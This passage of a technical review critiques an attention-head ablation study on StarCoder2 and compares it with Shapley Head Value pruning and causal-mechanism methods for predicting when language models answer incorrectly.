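The paper's abstract reports an accuracy increase of 13.6%, which is 271 divided by 2,000 and raises accuracy on this sample from 50% to 63.6%. But the full model is 50% accurate here only because the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. If a model is usually right in ordinary use, switching off the heads can correct fewer errors and spoil more correct predictions.

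In an invented example, switching off some heads corrects 35% of the model's errors but makes 7.9% of its correct predictions wrong. The table shows the effect on 2,000 predictions.

| Accuracy of the full model | Errors fixed | Correct predictions broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 79 | +13.6 points |
| 80% | 140 | 126 | +0.7 points |
| 90% | 70 | 142 | −3.6 points |

The gain disappears at an accuracy of about 82%. The actual numbers of fixed and broken predictions could be different, because the paper gives only the net change. But even in the best case, where the intervention fixed 271 errors and broke nothing, a model with 80% accuracy would gain only 5.4 points.

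A tool could do better by switching off the heads only when the correctness classifier predicts an error. Suppose the classifier in the invented example flags 70% of the errors and 30% of the correct predictions, and the intervention fixes errors and breaks correct predictions at the same rates whether or not they are flagged. At 80% accuracy, the tool would then fix 98 errors and break 38 correct predictions, raising accuracy by 3 points instead of 0.7. The paper doesn't test this combination.

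The correct token in the line-ending task is always a line ending, which is a further problem for this result, as it was for the classifier. If switching off some heads makes StarCoder2 end lines more often, it will fix errors in this sample and break almost nothing, but in ordinary code it would also put line breaks in the middle of statements. Testing the reduced model where the line should continue would show whether it has become better at deciding where a line ends. String literals could have a milder version of the problem, because a model that opens quotation marks more often will do better when the missing token is always the start of a string.

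*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports a similar effect in a classification task. Removing the six most influential heads reduced overall performance, whichever of three measures the researchers used to choose them. But removing some of the heads that mattered most for correct positive answers slightly increased the number of correct negative ones. The paper suggests that some heads reinforce competing signals and that the network has spare capacity to compensate. The model may also have become less likely to give a positive answer, which would turn some false positives into correct negatives.

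### Removing "good" heads also helped

On line endings, removing a small number of heads increased the number of correct predictions, whether those heads had high or low average SHAP values. The 3B model also collapsed after fewer removals of low-average heads than of high-average heads. Both results conflict with the simplest reading of the SHAP values, which is that heads with high averages help the model and heads with low averages push it toward wrong answers.

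One reason may be that the sign of an average SHAP value means very little. A head that is important to the classifier can have positive and negative values that nearly cancel out, and the remainder may depend on details such as how the trees combine features. The groups with high and low averages could therefore contain similar heads.

Katzy and colleagues could have avoided the problem by selecting heads based on the gap between cluster averages, because that measure has no sign to misread. They already use it in their main maps.

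The proposed explanation for the gains is that a model may contain several circuits that can produce a token, and that these may compete when the model makes a prediction. Removing a few heads could tip the competition towards a circuit that gives the right answer. Removing many more would eventually break the last working circuit, and the model's performance would collapse.

This could explain why removing either kind of head helps, since the classifier's SHAP values don't show which circuit a head belongs to. But the experiment doesn't identify any circuits, and the group says the idea needs more research. Recording which errors each head's removal fixes could help test it. If several heads belong to one interfering circuit, removing any of them should fix many of the same errors. If removal only makes the model more likely to end lines, the fixed errors should mostly be cases where a line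 ending was already a close second in probability.

### Zero is an unusual output

Setting a head's output to zero can harm a model's performance for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. Fekete and Bjerva (2024) point out in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* that a model never encounters these zeros in training, so it is hard to separate a head's importance from the effect of the zeros.

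Suppose one number in a head's output is always between 4.8 and 5.2. Later layers have adapted during training to a value of about 5, and only the small variation around it carries information about the text. Changing the number to 0 removes this variation but also shifts the hidden state by 5, far outside its normal range. Replacing the number with its average, 5, would remove the variation without causing that shift.

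This matters most for the collapse, where Katzy and colleagues set hundreds of outputs to zero at once. The random control has the same problem, but zeroing the highlighted heads shifts the hidden state further if their average outputs are larger. Repeating the experiment with each head's output set to its average instead of zero would show how much of the collapse comes from lost information.

### Shapley values for the language model's own heads

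Researchers can also apply the Shapley formula to the language model instead of the classifier. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) give each head a gate set to 1 (on) or 0 (off) and measure the model's accuracy with different sets of heads switched on. A head's Shapley Head Value is the change in accuracy when that head is switched on, averaged over all the orders in which the heads could be switched on. A negative value means the head lowers accuracy on average.

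In an invented example with two heads, accuracy is 33% with both off, 50% with only head A on, 60% with only head B on and 58% with both on. Head A adds 17 points if it is switched on first and subtracts 2 if it is switched on second, so its value is the average, +7.5, even though switching it off in the full model would raise accuracy from 58% to 60%. Held and Yang reduce this problem by removing heads from the full model in random orders and stopping when fewer than half are left, so the values mostly reflect a head's effect when most of the others are on.

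Random sampling is necessary because their model, XLM-R, has 144 heads, too many to test every possible set. They also stop testing a head once they are confident it isn't harmful.

They trained XLM-R on English examples from XNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then calculated the values separately for 15 languages, using 512 examples each, and removed the heads that were very probably harmful. These are the accuracies on about 5,000 separate test examples per language.

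| Language | Heads removed | Full model | Random heads removed | Harmful heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 84.1% | 81.5% | 85.1% |
| French | 5 | 77.7% | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Chinese | 9 | 73.5% | 70.8% | 77.2% |
| Swahili | 5 | 63.4% | 63.5% | 63.8% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points over all 15 languages. This is far less than 13.6 points but a more trustworthy estimate of what removing heads can achieve, because Held and Yang chose the heads on one set of examples, measured the gain on another, and did not balance right and wrong predictions. The sign of a value also has a clear meaning here, and removing the heads with negative values raised accuracy, as expected.

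Whether a head helps or harms can depend on the language. The fifth head in layer six had a negative value for 14 of the languages and a positive one for Swahili. In a second task, labelling parts of speech, the method found no harmful heads for 7 of 13 languages, but removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%.

Fekete and Bjerva used the same values to test whether heads are specific to a task. Two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The researchers calculated the values for 67 grammatical constructions and grouped those that relied on similar heads. For each construction, they switched off the ten most helpful heads and tested the model on all the other constructions. In three of BERT's six groups, accuracy fell significantly more on constructions in the same group than on those outside it. Only 2 of 125 randomly formed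 groups showed such a difference. The same comparison between Java tasks would show whether the highlighted heads in StarCoder2 are specific to line endings or strings.

Shapley Head Values measure a head's contribution to accuracy over a whole dataset, so they can't replace a classifier that predicts which individual answers are wrong. They also require much more computation. For a model with 144 heads, Held and Yang needed about 100 times as much as a gradient-based method, and several days on one graphics processor. StarCoder2's largest version has 1,920 heads, and each run of it takes far more computation. A faster check would be to switch off each head alone and compare its effect on accuracy with its SHAP value. A weak correlation would mean that the classifier's map is a poor guide to which heads affect correctness, at least when the other heads are present to compensate.

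### Predicting errors from parts known to matter

Katzy and colleagues first find heads that predict errors and then test whether they affect the output. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) work in the opposite order in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They locate a part of the hidden state that controls the answer, then use it to predict whether the answer is correct. They expected such features to remain reliable on unfamiliar inputs because the model uses them to produce its answer.

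One of the five tasks asks for the name that appears only once in a sentence. In "Anna and Ben were working at the café. Ben decided to give a book to", the answer is Anna, the first of the two names. To answer such sentences correctly, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to determine whether the answer is the first name or the second. The researchers looked for the part of the hidden state that holds this information by copying parts from one sentence into another and checking whether the answer changed as it should. They found it in layers 9 to 12, at the second occurrence of the repeated name.

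Their best method, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

1. The model answers a new question, such as the one about Anna and Ben.
2. The software copies the relevant part of its hidden state into a sentence that the model is known to answer correctly, such as "Clara and David were working at the shop. Clara decided to give a pen to". The normal answer is David, the second name.
3. If the copied part really holds "first name", the answer should change to Clara.
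4. The software repeats this with other known sentences. The more often the answer changes as expected, the more likely the original answer is to be correct.

The other tasks were to decide whether a price falls within a range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and obey an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. The researchers compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence (the probability of its own output) and with probes (linear classifiers trained on hidden states to predict correctness).

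On familiar inputs, a probe on the causal part of the hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.90 across the five tasks, compared with 0.73 for a probe on non-causal parts. A probe on the last token of the prompt averaged 0.88 and matched the causal probe on four of the five tasks. On MMLU, confidence did best, with an AUROC of 0.810.

The researchers then changed the inputs in ways that made the model less accurate without changing the task. These are the AUROC scores for five of the ten changes, with the best of four versions of the confidence score.

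| Change | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal part | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Example cities all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Misleading extra option in MMLU | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

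Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Confidence was erratic, with one version scoring 0.931 on longer Harry Potter passages but 0.491, no better than guessing, on reworded questions.

Part of this lead may come from the fact that counterfactual simulation runs the model several more times for each answer. Comparing the probes is fairer because they differ only in which part of the hidden state they use. Averaged over all ten changes, the probe on the causal part scores 0.78, the probe on the last token 0.71, and the probe on parts without the causal role 0.68. The causal probe's lead over the last-token probe comes almost entirely from the tasks about names, prices and cities. In the other two tasks, the causal part is at the last token, so these two probes use nearly the same information.

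The method has a large practical drawback, because someone must already know roughly how the model solves the task. That is feasible for finding a name in a sentence but much harder for a medical question. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues could use only the general format of multiple-choice questions, and their methods had no advantage there on familiar inputs. Counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, though, unlike a correctness classifier, which needs many.

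The researchers also found that some hidden states in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. They think the model computes the information in these states easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model may correctly identify which city a question is about and still give the wrong country.

These experiments use hidden states, so they don't show that attention features with a causal role would also transfer better. Researchers could test this with Katzy and colleagues' data by measuring how much each head in StarCoder2 affects the next token, training one classifier on the heads with the largest effects and another on an equal number of the remaining heads, and comparing the two on code from unfamiliar projects.
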